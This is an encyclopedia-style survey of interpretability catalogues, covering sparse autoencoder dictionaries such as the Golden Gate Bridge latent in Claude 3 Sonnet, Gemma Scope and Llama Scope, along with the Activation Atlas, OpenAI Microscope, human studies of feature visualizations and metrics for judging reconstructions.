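# Catalogues of neural network features: how they are made, used and kept, and whether they count as results

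## What a catalogue of network internals contains

A neural network is a program whose behaviour comes from numbers set by a training process. There are often billions of these numbers, and none comes with an explanation. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what happens inside trained networks, publish arguments about how particular networks work. They also publish catalogues of network internals, which are reference collections with thousands or millions of entries, each describing one small part of one network.

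### One entry

One of the best-known entries, numbered 34M/31164353, concerns the Golden Gate Bridge. It belongs to a set that Anthropic published in May 2024. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) recorded the activity in a middle layer of Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet and trained a second network to break that activity into about 34 million components. The entry describes component 31,164,353, which responds to the bridge.

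The entry shows snippets of text from the twenty inputs that activate the component most strongly, with the activating words shaded orange. Clicking on the number opens a larger, random sample. This sample matters because the strongest examples are nearly all about the bridge, while weaker ones extend to other San Francisco landmarks, similar bridges and monuments. An interactive map shows the entry close to those for Alcatraz and the Presidio and further from the one for Lake Tahoe.

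The article also reports that the component responds to pictures of the bridge, although the second network trained only on text. It is the most active component on the first sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in Chinese, Russian, Greek and other languages. When Templeton and colleagues held it at ten times its normal maximum, Claude began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Changing a model's output in this way is called steering. Readers can't try this themselves because Claude 3 Sonnet's weights are private, but Neuronpedia, a website that hosts entries for dozens of openly available models, lets visitors steer those models.

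Templeton and colleagues picked this entry because its meaning is easy to see. Ordinary entries can contain much less. Neuronpedia's entry 261226 for the fifth layer of Google's Gemma 3 27B has no description, though it has a button for generating one with a language model.

### Why the entries stopped being neurons

A network consists of layers of units, or neurons. For each input, a neuron outputs one number, its activation. A layer's activations form a list, the activation vector, which one can picture as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. A language model produces a vector at every layer for every token (a word or piece of a word).

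The obvious catalogue has one entry per neuron. This would work well if each neuron responded to one thing, as in the ideal image classifier described in *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), where one neuron fires only for the colour red and another only for a left-facing curve. But real networks contain polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, show one in the image network InceptionV1, number 4e:55, that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. To check whether cats and cars share some subtle shape, they used feature visualization, in which a computer optimises an image until it excites the neuron strongly. The images contained whiskers and furry legs as well as shiny car fronts, so the neuron does respond to unrelated things. Polysemantic neurons make a computation hard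 to trace, because if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, one connection stands for 25 possible relationships.

Olah and colleagues proposed a different unit, the feature, which is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is about a bridge". They claimed that features correspond to directions in activation space. A direction is a fixed mixture of neurons, such as equal parts of neurons 1 and 2. A single neuron is the special case where the mixture contains only that neuron.

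Treating features as directions also suggests why some neurons respond to several features. A space with 1,000 axes has room for only 1,000 directions at right angles to one another, but for many more that are almost at right angles. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks use these near-perpendicular directions to store more features than they have neurons. The features interfere with each other a little, which does little harm as long as only a few are present in any one input. Elhage and colleagues showed this happening in small networks they built. Superposition forces some neurons to be polysemantic, but *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that neurons can be polysemantic without it. A network could spread ten features over ten neurons in mixed proportions and have no superposition. The same essay also shows how poorly neuron-by-neuron description can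 work. GPT-4 wrote short explanations for the 307,000 neurons of GPT-2, and only 5,203 of them, under 2%, accounted for more than half of the variation in a neuron's activity.

### The sparse autoencoder

If the features are directions, somebody has to find them. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a simple network that researchers train on the activation vectors of the network they are studying. Its encoder turns an activation vector x into a long list of numbers, most of them zero. Each unit that produces one of these numbers is a latent. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, latent i computes

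fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where eᵢ is a list of learned weights, bᵢ is a learned offset and ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x. Every latent has its own direction dᵢ, and the decoder adds these up in proportion to the latents' activity:

x̂ = c + f₁(x)d₁ + f₂(x)d₂ + … + fₘ(x)dₘ

Here c is another learned offset and m is the number of latents, known as the dictionary size or width. Training adjusts all the weights to make the following loss as small as possible on average:

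‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)‖dᵢ‖

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second penalises activity, which pushes most latents to zero, and λ sets its weight relative to the first. The second term includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because training could otherwise avoid the penalty by making every fᵢ tiny and every dᵢ long.

In a made-up example, a layer of four neurons has the activation vector x = (3.6, 2.4, 1.4, 0.6). Its dictionary has eight latents, three of which are active, and c is zero.

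| Latent responds to | Direction dᵢ | Activity fᵢ(x) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| bridges | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 4 | (2, 2, 2, 2) |
| San Francisco | (0.5, 0.5, −0.5, −0.5) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| travel writing | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | 1 | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Sum, x̂ | | | (3.5, 2.5, 1.5, 0.5) |

The reconstruction misses each neuron by 0.1, so the first term of the loss is 0.04. With λ at 0.1, the second term is 0.1 × (4 + 2 + 1) = 0.7. Someone looking only at the first neuron would see 3.6 and could not tell that three things had contributed to it.

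The penalty also distorts the measured activities, so the researcher's settings partly determine what the catalogue contains. With these three directions fixed, the loss is lowest when each activity is λ/2 below the value in the table. This effect is called shrinkage. At λ = 0.1, it lowers each latent's activity by 0.05. At λ = 2, the travel-writing latent's activity falls to zero, although nothing in the network under study has changed.

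The average number of latents active per token is called L0 (*How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, 2026). In the toy example it is 3. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million latents, and in all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in Claude's activations, which leaves up to 35% outside the catalogue.

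A transcoder is similar to an SAE, but it predicts the output of one of the network's components from that component's input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. The component is usually an MLP, the block in each layer of a language model that contains its neurons. Transcoders are useful for tracing computation because they can replace a step of it.

Early results seemed to favour switching from neurons to latents. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 latents that were easier to interpret. Templeton and colleagues compared a random subset of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet with every neuron in the preceding layers. For 82% of these latents, no neuron had a correlation above 0.3.

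Work from 2026 has weakened that case and made the neuron a serious candidate for a catalogue entry again. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that about 200 neurons almost completely account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured the MLP after its final mixing step, where the individual neurons are no longer visible. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder latents are near-copies of single neurons. In late layers of the Gemma 3 models, these copies make up 5.9% to 37.1% of the dictionary, depending on model size, but 57.9% to 82.8% of all activity. These results don't contradict the 82% figure, which comes from the residual stream, the running total that all layers write to, where single neurons should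 be harder to spot. Neurons also still do worse on weak activations, where their unrelated meanings show up.

### A latent is not yet a feature

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) defines a latent as a pair of encoder and decoder that the SAE learns, and a feature as a property of the model that such pairs may capture. Much of the literature uses the terms more loosely. Templeton and colleagues call the units of their SAE "features", and *Mapping LLMs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Hussein, Raval and colleagues, 2025) uses "the latent" for the whole list of numbers.

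The loose usage matters because latents and features don't correspond one to one. The 1-million dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet has one San Francisco latent, the 4-million dictionary has two in its place, and the 34-million dictionary has eleven. The network was the same each time, so at most one of these counts can be the number of San Francisco features, and nothing in the dictionaries indicates which. Some features have no latent. Claude can list every London borough, yet Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them. About 65% of the latents in the largest dictionary never fired on a test sample of ten million tokens, so they have no apparent feature.

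Better training will not remove every mismatch. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that if two features always occur together in the data, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them. It therefore calls an SAE's directions "candidate" feature directions. Whether two latents count as the same also depends on how they are compared. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that two latents from different dictionaries can have exactly the same direction but never be active on the same input, or have directions at right angles but be active on exactly the same inputs.

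The written label is a third, separate item, and it can describe a latent poorly. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (2026) examines a latent that was active on "growing" in the phrase "growing grim about the mouth". A language model had labelled the latent as being about physical action or exertion, which hardly fits the phrase. The latent's strongest examples suggest that it is about verbs that take a body part, which fits this use of "growing".

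### Four kinds of catalogue

The word "catalogue" covers four products. One is the activation map, a picture of a network's activation space in which nearby regions stand for similar activations. It can be made without deciding in advance what the entries are. The Activation Atlas mapped an image network this way. Hussein and colleagues drew a related map of 16,384 latents from a Gemma model, which showed that a large share of them concern programming.

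A neuron index has a page for every unit; OpenAI Microscope is the classic example. A released dictionary, such as Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, is a set of files containing trained encoder and decoder weights. It has no examples or labels until somebody runs text through it and stores the results. A platform does this for many dictionaries and makes the results searchable in one place. The search on Neuronpedia, one such platform, covers more than 50 million latents and other vectors.

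Newer projects don't fit neatly into these categories. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) presents a browsable collection whose entries are groups of neurons. After "an", one group of six neurons promotes words that begin with a vowel, and removing the group spoils most of those predictions. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (Lin and Chanin, 2026) describes autoencoders that translate an activation vector directly into English and back, though the English sometimes contains made-up details. These autoencoders have no fixed list of entries, so they are closer to an instrument than to a catalogue.

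The main dates are these:

- **2019:** Researchers at OpenAI and Google publish the Activation Atlas.
- **2020:** Olah and colleagues publish *Zoom In*, and OpenAI opens Microscope.
- **2022:** Elhage and colleagues demonstrate superposition in toy networks.
- **2023:** Neuronpedia starts. In October Bricken and colleagues publish their latents with a link for browsing all of them.
- **2024:** The Claude 3 Sonnet dictionaries appear in May. Gemma Scope and Llama Scope supply dictionaries that anyone can download.
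- **2025:** In March Neuronpedia makes its code public along with four terabytes of data, as its blog, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*, records.
- **2026:** Alibaba's Qwen-Scope and the natural language autoencoders arrive on Neuronpedia in May. In November the site adds 8.6 million plain neurons from nine models.

### Two questions about catalogues

Templeton and colleagues argue that a dictionary has to be built only once, and that researchers can then usually find the entries that matter for a new problem with one or a few prompts, while older methods need a purpose-built dataset for every concept. One can check whether researchers have made discoveries by using catalogues this way.

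The other question is whether a catalogue is a result in itself, adding to knowledge even if nobody uses it. Templeton and colleagues are more guarded about this. They concede that they have no ground truth to optimise for and no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet has. Their 34 million entries describe a sparse autoencoder, but it is much less clear how many of them also describe Claude.

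## The Activation Atlas and OpenAI Microscope

Shan Carter, Ludwig Schubert and Chris Olah worked on two early catalogues of image networks, the Activation Atlas of 2019 and OpenAI Microscope of 2020. The atlas maps combinations of neurons, while Microscope has a page for each neuron. Both use pictures made by feature visualization, so their reliability depends partly on that technique.

### Building an atlas

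Carter, Armstrong and colleagues worked with InceptionV1 in *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (2019). InceptionV1 was trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, to sort photographs into 1,000 classes such as "fireboat" and "carbonara". Carter and colleagues compared its neurons to letters. The 26 letters can spell any English word, but we learn more about what English can express from common words than from the alphabet. They likewise expected to learn more from neurons that fire together than from neurons one at a time.

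Neurons can combine in far too many ways for anyone to look through. The Activation Atlas therefore records the combinations that real images produce.

InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same neurons to every patch of an image. One layer produces hundreds of activation vectors per image, one for each overlapping patch. A vector might contain 512 numbers. Carter and his co-workers ran a million random training images through the network and kept one vector from each, taken at a random position away from the edges.

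They then laid the vectors out on a flat surface using UMAP, an algorithm designed to keep neighbouring points in a high-dimensional space close together. They drew a grid over this layout, averaged the vectors in each cell and ran feature visualization on each average. This gives a mosaic of small synthetic images, in which the size of a cell can show how many vectors went into it.

Feature visualization needed a small change for this purpose. To make a picture of a direction v, one normally searches for an image whose activation vector h has a large dot product with v. The dot product is large when h points along v, but it can also be large just because h is long. Carter and colleagues used this objective instead:

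(h · v)ⁿ⁺¹ / (‖h‖ ‖v‖)ⁿ

This is the dot product of h and v multiplied by the nth power of the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is 1 if the vectors point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and v is (1, 0). One image produces h = (4, 0) and another produces h = (5, 5). The second image scores higher on the plain dot product, by 5 to 4, although half of its activity is in a neuron that v doesn't involve. With n = 1, the second image's score falls to about 3.5 and the first one's stays at 4. Each cell in an atlas stands for a particular mixture of neurons, so an image with the wrong proportions would misrepresent it. The researchers also found that "whitening" the activation space, which evens out its spread in different directions, can improve the pictures, though they don't fully understand why.

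Each cell also has a label, which is the class it most supports. The network computes a score called a logit for every class before it gives its answer. For class c, the attribution of an activation vector h is

h · ∇ₕ logit_c

The gradient, ∇ₕ logit_c, gives the rate at which the score for class c rises as each neuron's activation increases. Multiplying each rate by the neuron's activation and adding up the products estimates how much the vector contributed to the score. If two neurons have activations of 2 and 3, and the fireboat score rises by 0.5 per unit of the first and falls by 0.1 per unit of the second, the attribution is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.7. The cell's label comes from the average attribution of the vectors in it.

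In the last layer, mixed5b, the scores depend linearly on the activations, so this calculation is straightforward. For earlier layers, the calculation treats everything between the layer and the output as if it were linear. The labels in these layers can be fairly arbitrary because a texture alone rarely indicates a single class.

### What the map showed

In mixed4c, a layer about halfway through the network, animal heads fill the top left of the atlas. Fur appears below them, followed by legs and feet on different surfaces, then bare ground, which shades into beaches and open water. Text, people and fruit have regions elsewhere. Very few ImageNet classes are about people, but the cells that show people support classes such as "hammer", "flute" and "bow tie", objects that people in the photographs hold or wear. The skin colour in these cells is rather uniform, which Carter and colleagues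 suspect reflects the training data.

Atlases of successive layers show some concepts separating and others merging. Mixed4a has a vague area for mammals, while mixed4b has separate areas for animals and people. Mixed4c has separate cells for sand and water, both of which support the class "sandbar", and mixed5b has cells that contain sand and water together.

To study a single class, the researchers faded out the cells that contributed little to it. For "fireboat" in mixed4d, this left clusters of windows, cranes and water. The windows supported "streetcar" even more strongly than "fireboat". Comparing the two classes suggested that the background helps to separate them, with water counting towards fireboats and buildings towards streetcars. This is a plausible reading of a picture, but the researchers chose the example by hand and didn't change any images to check their reading.

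They did run such a check for other pairs, using class activation atlases, which leave out everything that doesn't contribute to a chosen class. These atlases often include surroundings. Carter (2019), a Google blog post also called *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, shows one for "ibex" with rocky hillsides as well as horns and brown fur. When an atlas compares two classes, cells are placed to the left or right according to which class they favour.

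In the comparison of grey whales with great white sharks, one cell on the shark side looked like a baseball. Carter and colleagues concluded that the network used one detector for both the red stitching on a baseball and the white teeth and pink mouth of a shark. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network's top classification changed to "great white shark", and with a larger baseball it changed to "baseball". Similarly, a detector that mostly supported "steam locomotive" also helped the network to recognise scuba divers, apparently by their air tanks.

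They then tried ten patches for each comparison on 1,000 training images of the class in question. The patches changed the answer to the intended class in about 40% of images, or about 50% when they chose the best corner and size for each image. Success varied a lot. OpenAI's announcement of the atlas (2019) reports that noodles turned a frying pan into a wok 45% of the time, while some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

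Adversarial patches that a computer optimises to fool a network work far more reliably, as Carter and colleagues concede. They value their own patches because people came up with them by looking at the atlas. This can fairly be counted as a discovery made with a catalogue, because people used the map to predict a specific mistake and an experiment then confirmed it. It is harder to tell how much the map helped, because the patches were compared with random noise, not with patches that people had thought of without an atlas. Someone without the atlas might well guess that adding noodles would make the network label an image a wok, but would be unlikely to guess that adding a baseball would make it label one a shark.

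### What an atlas leaves out

An atlas contains only combinations of neuron activations that occur in the sampled images. Carter and colleagues sampled the training set to learn what the network had learned from it, and found that 100,000 activations were often sufficient. An atlas made from different images would reflect those images as much as the network.

An atlas also doesn't show how the combinations are built. The same neuron takes part in many of them, but a reader can't see what two distant cells have in common, or what would happen if they were mixed in a new way. This was the trade-off for avoiding the enormous number of possible combinations.

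Two atlases are hard to compare. Similar features appear in unrelated places in the maps of two layers, and a reader can learn little from comparing the maps of two slightly different models. Carter and his co-workers therefore considered the atlas inadequate for helping researchers improve a model step by step. This difficulty is also a serious weakness in a reference work, because knowing where a feature is on one map doesn't help a reader find it on another.

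The settings matter too. UMAP can give a different layout from t-SNE, a similar algorithm, and the grid size is as arbitrary as the bar width in a histogram. A badly chosen grid can average an important feature away. Smooth paths across the map, such as one from a single person to a crowd, may not be smooth in the original space. The researchers also tried clustering algorithms such as k-means, which would have guaranteed that each average lay close to real activations, but rejected them partly because the pictures were "subjectively worse and less interpretable". Choosing a method this way is reasonable for an exploratory tool, but it makes the clarity of the atlas weak evidence about how clearly the network separates its concepts.

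### A page for every neuron

Microscope avoids the problem of layout because it uses the network's own units. OpenAI's *Microscope* announcement (2020) describes a collection of visualizations of every significant layer and neuron in several widely studied vision networks. It gives the number of networks as eight in one place and nine in another. It calls the networks "model organisms", a term from biology for species such as the fruit fly that many laboratories study in detail.

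Every neuron in Microscope has its own web address. OpenAI's announcement gives the example of a claim that neuron 4c:447 in InceptionV1 detects cars and gets its input from a wheel detector, 4b:373, and a window detector, 4b:237. Readers can open the three pages and judge whether the pictures fit the claim. A link also shows which network the claim is about, which had been confusing because there were five versions of InceptionV1. Making claims easy to check was one of OpenAI's three purposes for Microscope.

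Microscope was also meant to save researchers time. The software for making the pictures was already public but tedious to use, and Microscope cut the time needed to look at a neuron from minutes to seconds. Finally, OpenAI wanted people without much computing power to be able to do interpretability research, since visualizing a whole network can take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor.

OpenAI says the speed was essential for discovering unexpected features such as high-low frequency detectors. These neurons respond to a boundary between fine detail and a smooth area, which often occurs where a sharp object stands in front of a blurred background. This is a good argument for browsing, since people who search only for features they have already thought of would probably not have looked for this one. However, the evidence is the builders' own account of how they worked, and it includes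 only one such example.

Microscope, as an index of neurons, gives every entry a fixed name so that people can cite it and return to it, but many of its entries are polysemantic. The atlas shows meaningful combinations but doesn't give them permanent names. Later catalogues tried to provide both meaningful entries and fixed names. The interactive browser in Fel (2024), *Sparks of Explainability*, covers the most important concepts for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes in a ResNet, another type of image network. Fel extracts the concepts with dictionary learning, the family of methods that includes sparse autoencoders, and visualizes them with MACO, a newer feature visualization method.

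### Do the pictures help people?

Feature visualization usually starts from random noise, and without further help the optimised image tends to be a fine-grained pattern that means nothing to a person. Researchers therefore add regularization, which pushes the image towards something more natural. In a common version, the computer looks for the image x that maximises

s(x) − λR(x)

where s(x) is the neuron's activation, R(x) is a penalty for unnatural-looking images and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that the picture then reflects the penalty as well as the neuron. If R penalises differences between neighbouring pixels, for example, the picture will be smooth even if smoothness has no effect on the neuron.

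People accepted this because photographs have a problem too. Dog eyes nearly always appear with dog faces, so a row of dog photographs can't show which of the two a neuron responds to. An optimised image should contain only what affects the neuron's activation.

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) tested whether feature visualizations help people predict what a network does. Participants saw reference images for one channel of InceptionV1, meaning one neuron applied across the whole image, then chose which of two new photographs would activate it strongly. With synthetic reference images they were right 82% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. With ImageNet photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time, and were also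 faster and more confident.

These were small laboratory experiments, with 10 and 23 participants, but the result held when the researchers varied the conditions. Experts did no better than lay people, and channels known for their clear visualizations gave no significant advantage over random ones. With one reference image, accuracy was 65% for synthetic images and 73% for photographs. An atlas cell also has only one synthetic image, though none of these participants saw an atlas.

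Synthetic images may help most when a task requires separating a cause from things that merely accompany it, which choosing between two different photographs doesn't. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) designed a task that requires it. They took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square covering a different part. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to pick the copy with the higher activation.

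The 323 crowdworkers were right about 60% of the time without reference images and about 67% of the time with synthetic ones. They were right 66% to 67% of the time with photographs, with a mixture of both, and with photographs blurred everywhere except at the important spot. So the synthetic images helped a little but had no advantage over photographs, even on the task that suited synthetic images best.

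Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the original task on a much larger scale, with 767 units from nine networks and more than 130,000 responses. Photographs worked better than synthetic images as references in every network where they compared the two, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than InceptionV1. For two of the networks, they also made the task slightly harder by taking the photographs to choose between from the 99th percentile of a unit's activations instead of the most extreme examples in the whole dataset. Accuracy dropped almost to chance with synthetic references and fell sharply with photographs, so people who can recognise a unit's strongest examples may still understand little of what it usually does.

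The same researchers estimated that testing all of InceptionV1's roughly 7,000 units in this way would take more than 200,000 responses and cost about $25,000. That is affordable for one famous network, but at the same price per unit, testing Anthropic's dictionary of 34 million latents would cost about $120 million. Large catalogues therefore have to rely on automated tests.

### Does the network treat them like photographs?

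A picture might also mislead because the network processes it in an unusual way. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) examined this in *Don't trust your eyes* by feeding visualizations back into InceptionV1. They used the units in its last layer, each of which stands for one class, so it was clear what each picture was supposed to show.

For each layer, they measured how similarly two images activated the neurons, using a correlation based on the neurons' order from least to most active. They scaled the results so that two photographs of the same class scored 1 on average and photographs of different classes scored 0. If a cat visualization works like a cat photograph, it should score close to 1 when compared with cat photographs. Through the first two thirds of the network, the score was close to 0, meaning that the cat visualization was about as similar to photographs of pizzas or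 aeroplanes as to photographs of cats. The score rose only in the last third.

Some difference in the early layers is expected, since they respond to textures and a visualization lacks the texture of a photograph. But the mismatch continued into layers that researchers had described as responding to parts of objects, where a good visualization of a cat should resemble a cat. The result may not fully apply to Microscope or the atlas, because most of their pictures show hidden layers, with fewer layers between the image and the target.

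Geirhos and colleagues also proved that there is a limit to what such pictures can guarantee. Suppose that f(x) is a unit's activation on image x, and that someone knows the images with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values, f_max and f_min. To predict the activation on any other image, they could always guess the midpoint, which would be wrong by at most

(f_max − f_min) / 2

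For neural networks in general, no other way of guessing can guarantee a smaller error. No method can even guarantee a correct answer about whether f(x) is closer to the maximum or the minimum. This is because two units can share the same extremes and differ everywhere else. One might have an activation of 0.9 on nearly every image and the other 0.1, even though their visualizations are identical.

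This theorem concerns the worst case, and the 82% accuracy in the first human study shows that real visualizations do contain useful information. The theorem's reasoning also applies to photographs, because a short list of those that activate a unit most strongly doesn't establish how the unit ordinarily behaves. This is a good reason for a catalogue entry to include weaker examples, as the entry for the Golden Gate Bridge does.

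A separate problem arises when the people who publish a network have an interest in hiding something. Geirhos and colleagues, and Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2024) in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, showed that someone who controls a network can make its visualizations misleading while hardly changing its behaviour on ordinary images. In the cases Bareeva and colleagues checked, the photographs that activated a feature most strongly still revealed what it responded to.

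Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization to explore a network but not to confirm a claim about it, and always combining it with other evidence such as photographs. The baseball experiment already followed this pattern. The researchers got the idea from a synthetic picture but tested it on a real photograph with a baseball pasted in, so the result holds even if the synthetic picture was unreliable. A claim based only on how a Microscope page looks has no such test to support it.

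### Newer pictures, and trouble with photographs

Researchers have since produced much clearer visualizations. In *VITAL*, Görgün, Schiele and Fischer (2025) tested older methods by making pictures for the class units of a ResNet-50 and having the same network classify them. It assigned the intended class to only 21% of the pictures from a standard method and 29% of those from MACO.

Their own method, VITAL, adjusts an image until the activations in several layers have a similar distribution to those produced by real images of the class, or by real image patches that strongly activate the neuron, rather than pushing a neuron's activation as high as possible. This discourages the repeated eyes and patterns common in older visualizations. The network classified 99.9% of VITAL's pictures as intended. CLIP, a separate network that matches images with text, recognized 67% of them, compared with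 13% for MACO and 69% for real photographs.

In a study with 58 participants, people's own descriptions of the class pictures were closer to the right answer with VITAL than with the other methods. VITAL also did better for neurons inside the network, but for those the participants rated how closely a picture resembled the real images that activate the neuron most. VITAL starts from images of that kind, which explains part of its advantage. For the same reason, its pictures can't serve as an independent check on the photographs in a catalogue.

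Zhou and colleagues went further and replaced the single best image with a sample of typical ones. They draw images from the distribution

q(x) ∝ p(x) exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the activation of the feature, and β determines how strongly the sample favours high activations. When β is zero, the formula gives ordinary images. As β rises, images that activate the feature become more common, but unnatural ones remain unlikely. In practice an image generator known as a diffusion model takes the place of p(x).

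They applied this to transcoder latents from DINOv3, a recent vision network. Four people rated sets of images for 100 random latents, without knowing which method had produced them, from 1 to 4 on how clearly the images shared a meaning. The new method averaged 2.92 and MACO 1.92. That is a large improvement, but the study didn't include photographs, which had beaten synthetic images in the earlier experiments. The raters also judged only how clear the images were, not whether they helped anyone to predict an activation. Using a generator also makes it unclear which parts of a picture come from the network under study and which from the generator, as Görgün and colleagues note about such methods.

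Photographs have proved harder to use than they seemed in 2020. Zhou and colleagues argue that when a fixed activation threshold determines which photographs are collected, a small change in the threshold can change the collection considerably. In vision transformers, a newer type of network that divides an image into patches, a latent may be active in only one or two patches. The whole photograph then reveals little about the latent, so *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) shows the most active patches instead.

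The patch where a latent is most active may not be the patch that caused the activation, because a vision transformer mixes information from all over the image. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) traced activations back to the patches that caused them. One latent that seemed to respond to an open mouth also depended on eyes and a nose. Inserting the traced patches into images restored the activation better than inserting the patches where the latent had been most active.

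## Open releases of sparse autoencoders

Cataloguing latents, unlike cataloguing neurons, requires a trained dictionary as well as the network, and many researchers use a dictionary that somebody else has published. The largest releases are suites of hundreds of dictionaries for one family of models. A suite covers many or all of a model's layers, often at several sites within each layer, with different widths and sparsity levels.

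A dictionary describes only the layer and site whose activations it was trained on, so tracing a computation through a model requires one for every step. Nobody knows the right width or sparsity, so the makers publish several versions of each dictionary and let users choose.

### What the first large suite cost

Google DeepMind (2024) announced Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs for Gemma 2, on 31 July 2024. Gemma 2 is a family of fairly small language models whose weights anyone can download. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024) describes more than 400 SAEs with over 30 million latents in total, though many of these probably overlap. The models with about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters have SAEs at three sites in every layer: the output of the attention block (which moves information between tokens), the output of the MLP, and the residual stream. The 27-billion-parameter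 model has them at only three layers. Widths range from 16,384 latents to about a million. Each combination of layer, site and width comes at several sparsity levels, so the full release has over 2,000 sets of weights.

Handling the activations was much of the difficulty. Most of the SAEs were trained on activations from 8 billion tokens of text. In the 9B model, each token produces a vector of roughly 3,500 numbers at a given site. At four bytes per number, that makes about 100 tebibytes for one site in one layer, and the whole project filled about 20 pebibytes, or more than 20 million gigabytes. The team stored the activations on disk so that it could retrain SAEs with different settings, since storing them for 10 to 100 days usually cost at least ten times less than generating them again. Training one SAE at full speed also required reading more than a gibibyte per second, so the team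 built servers that let several training runs share the same data.

The project used more than a fifth of the computing that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. Its SAEs together have hundreds of billions of parameters. Each SAE has two parameters for every pairing of a latent with an entry of the activation vector, one in the encoder and one in the decoder. An SAE with a million latents and 3,500 entries therefore has about 7 billion parameters, not far below the number in the model under study.

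Lieberum and colleagues also had text that outsiders don't have, and trained the SAEs on the same mixture that Google had used for the first Gemma models. The choice of text affects the catalogue, much as the choice of images affects an activation atlas. The SAEs did worst on Europarl, a multilingual collection of European Parliament proceedings, and the researchers suspect this is because the training text was mostly English.

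The SAEs are of a type called JumpReLU. If zᵢ is the encoder's raw output for latent i, then

fᵢ(x) = zᵢ if zᵢ > θᵢ, and 0 otherwise

where θᵢ is a threshold that training sets separately for each latent. The loss is the reconstruction error plus λ times the number of active latents. A latent therefore costs the same at an activity of 1 as at 10, which removes the cause of shrinkage.

*Llama Scope* (2024) presents 256 SAEs that OpenMOSS, a team at Fudan University, trained for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They cover every layer, and each has about 32,000 or 128,000 latents. OpenMOSS used a TopK method, which keeps a fixed number of the most active latents and sets the rest to zero, and then converted the SAEs to JumpReLU. The team could find no meaning in about 10% of the latents. One A100, a graphics processor common in university clusters, is enough to train one such SAE, so many groups can train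 a single dictionary, but few can afford the computing for hundreds.

### What the scores measure

L0 measures how sparse a dictionary is. There are two common ways of measuring how accurate it is. The first is the fraction of variance unexplained:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² / average of ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x̄ is the average activation vector. An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the SAE does no better than always predicting the average.

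The second is delta loss. Researchers replace x with x̂ while the language model is running and measure how much worse it becomes at predicting the next token. Many papers convert this into a score called loss recovered:

(L_zero − L_SAE) / (L_zero − L_model)

L_model is the model's normal prediction loss, L_SAE is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activations, and L_zero is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. If these are 2.0, 2.1 and 12.0, the score is (12.0 − 2.1) / (12.0 − 2.0), or 0.99. The score is this high mainly because zeroing the activations raises the loss so much. An SAE that raised the loss from 2.0 to 2.5 would still score 0.95.

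Autoencoders with similar FVU can differ in delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues found similar FVU at all three sites but consistently higher delta loss in the residual stream. Later layers get all their input from the residual stream, and one MLP adds only a small part of it, so an error in the MLP's output raises the loss less than an error in the whole stream.

The two measures also disagreed when Lieberum and colleagues tested whether SAEs for a base model, which has only learned to continue text, still work on the chat version. They generated 1,024 responses with the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and reconstructed the activations. The base-model SAEs did almost as well as SAEs made for the chat version on delta loss, but less well on FVU. The researchers guess that fine-tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses its old features, and adds some chat-specific ones that matter little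 for predicting the next token. If they are right, an SAE could score well on delta loss yet lack the features that someone studying a chatbot's refusals most wants to find.

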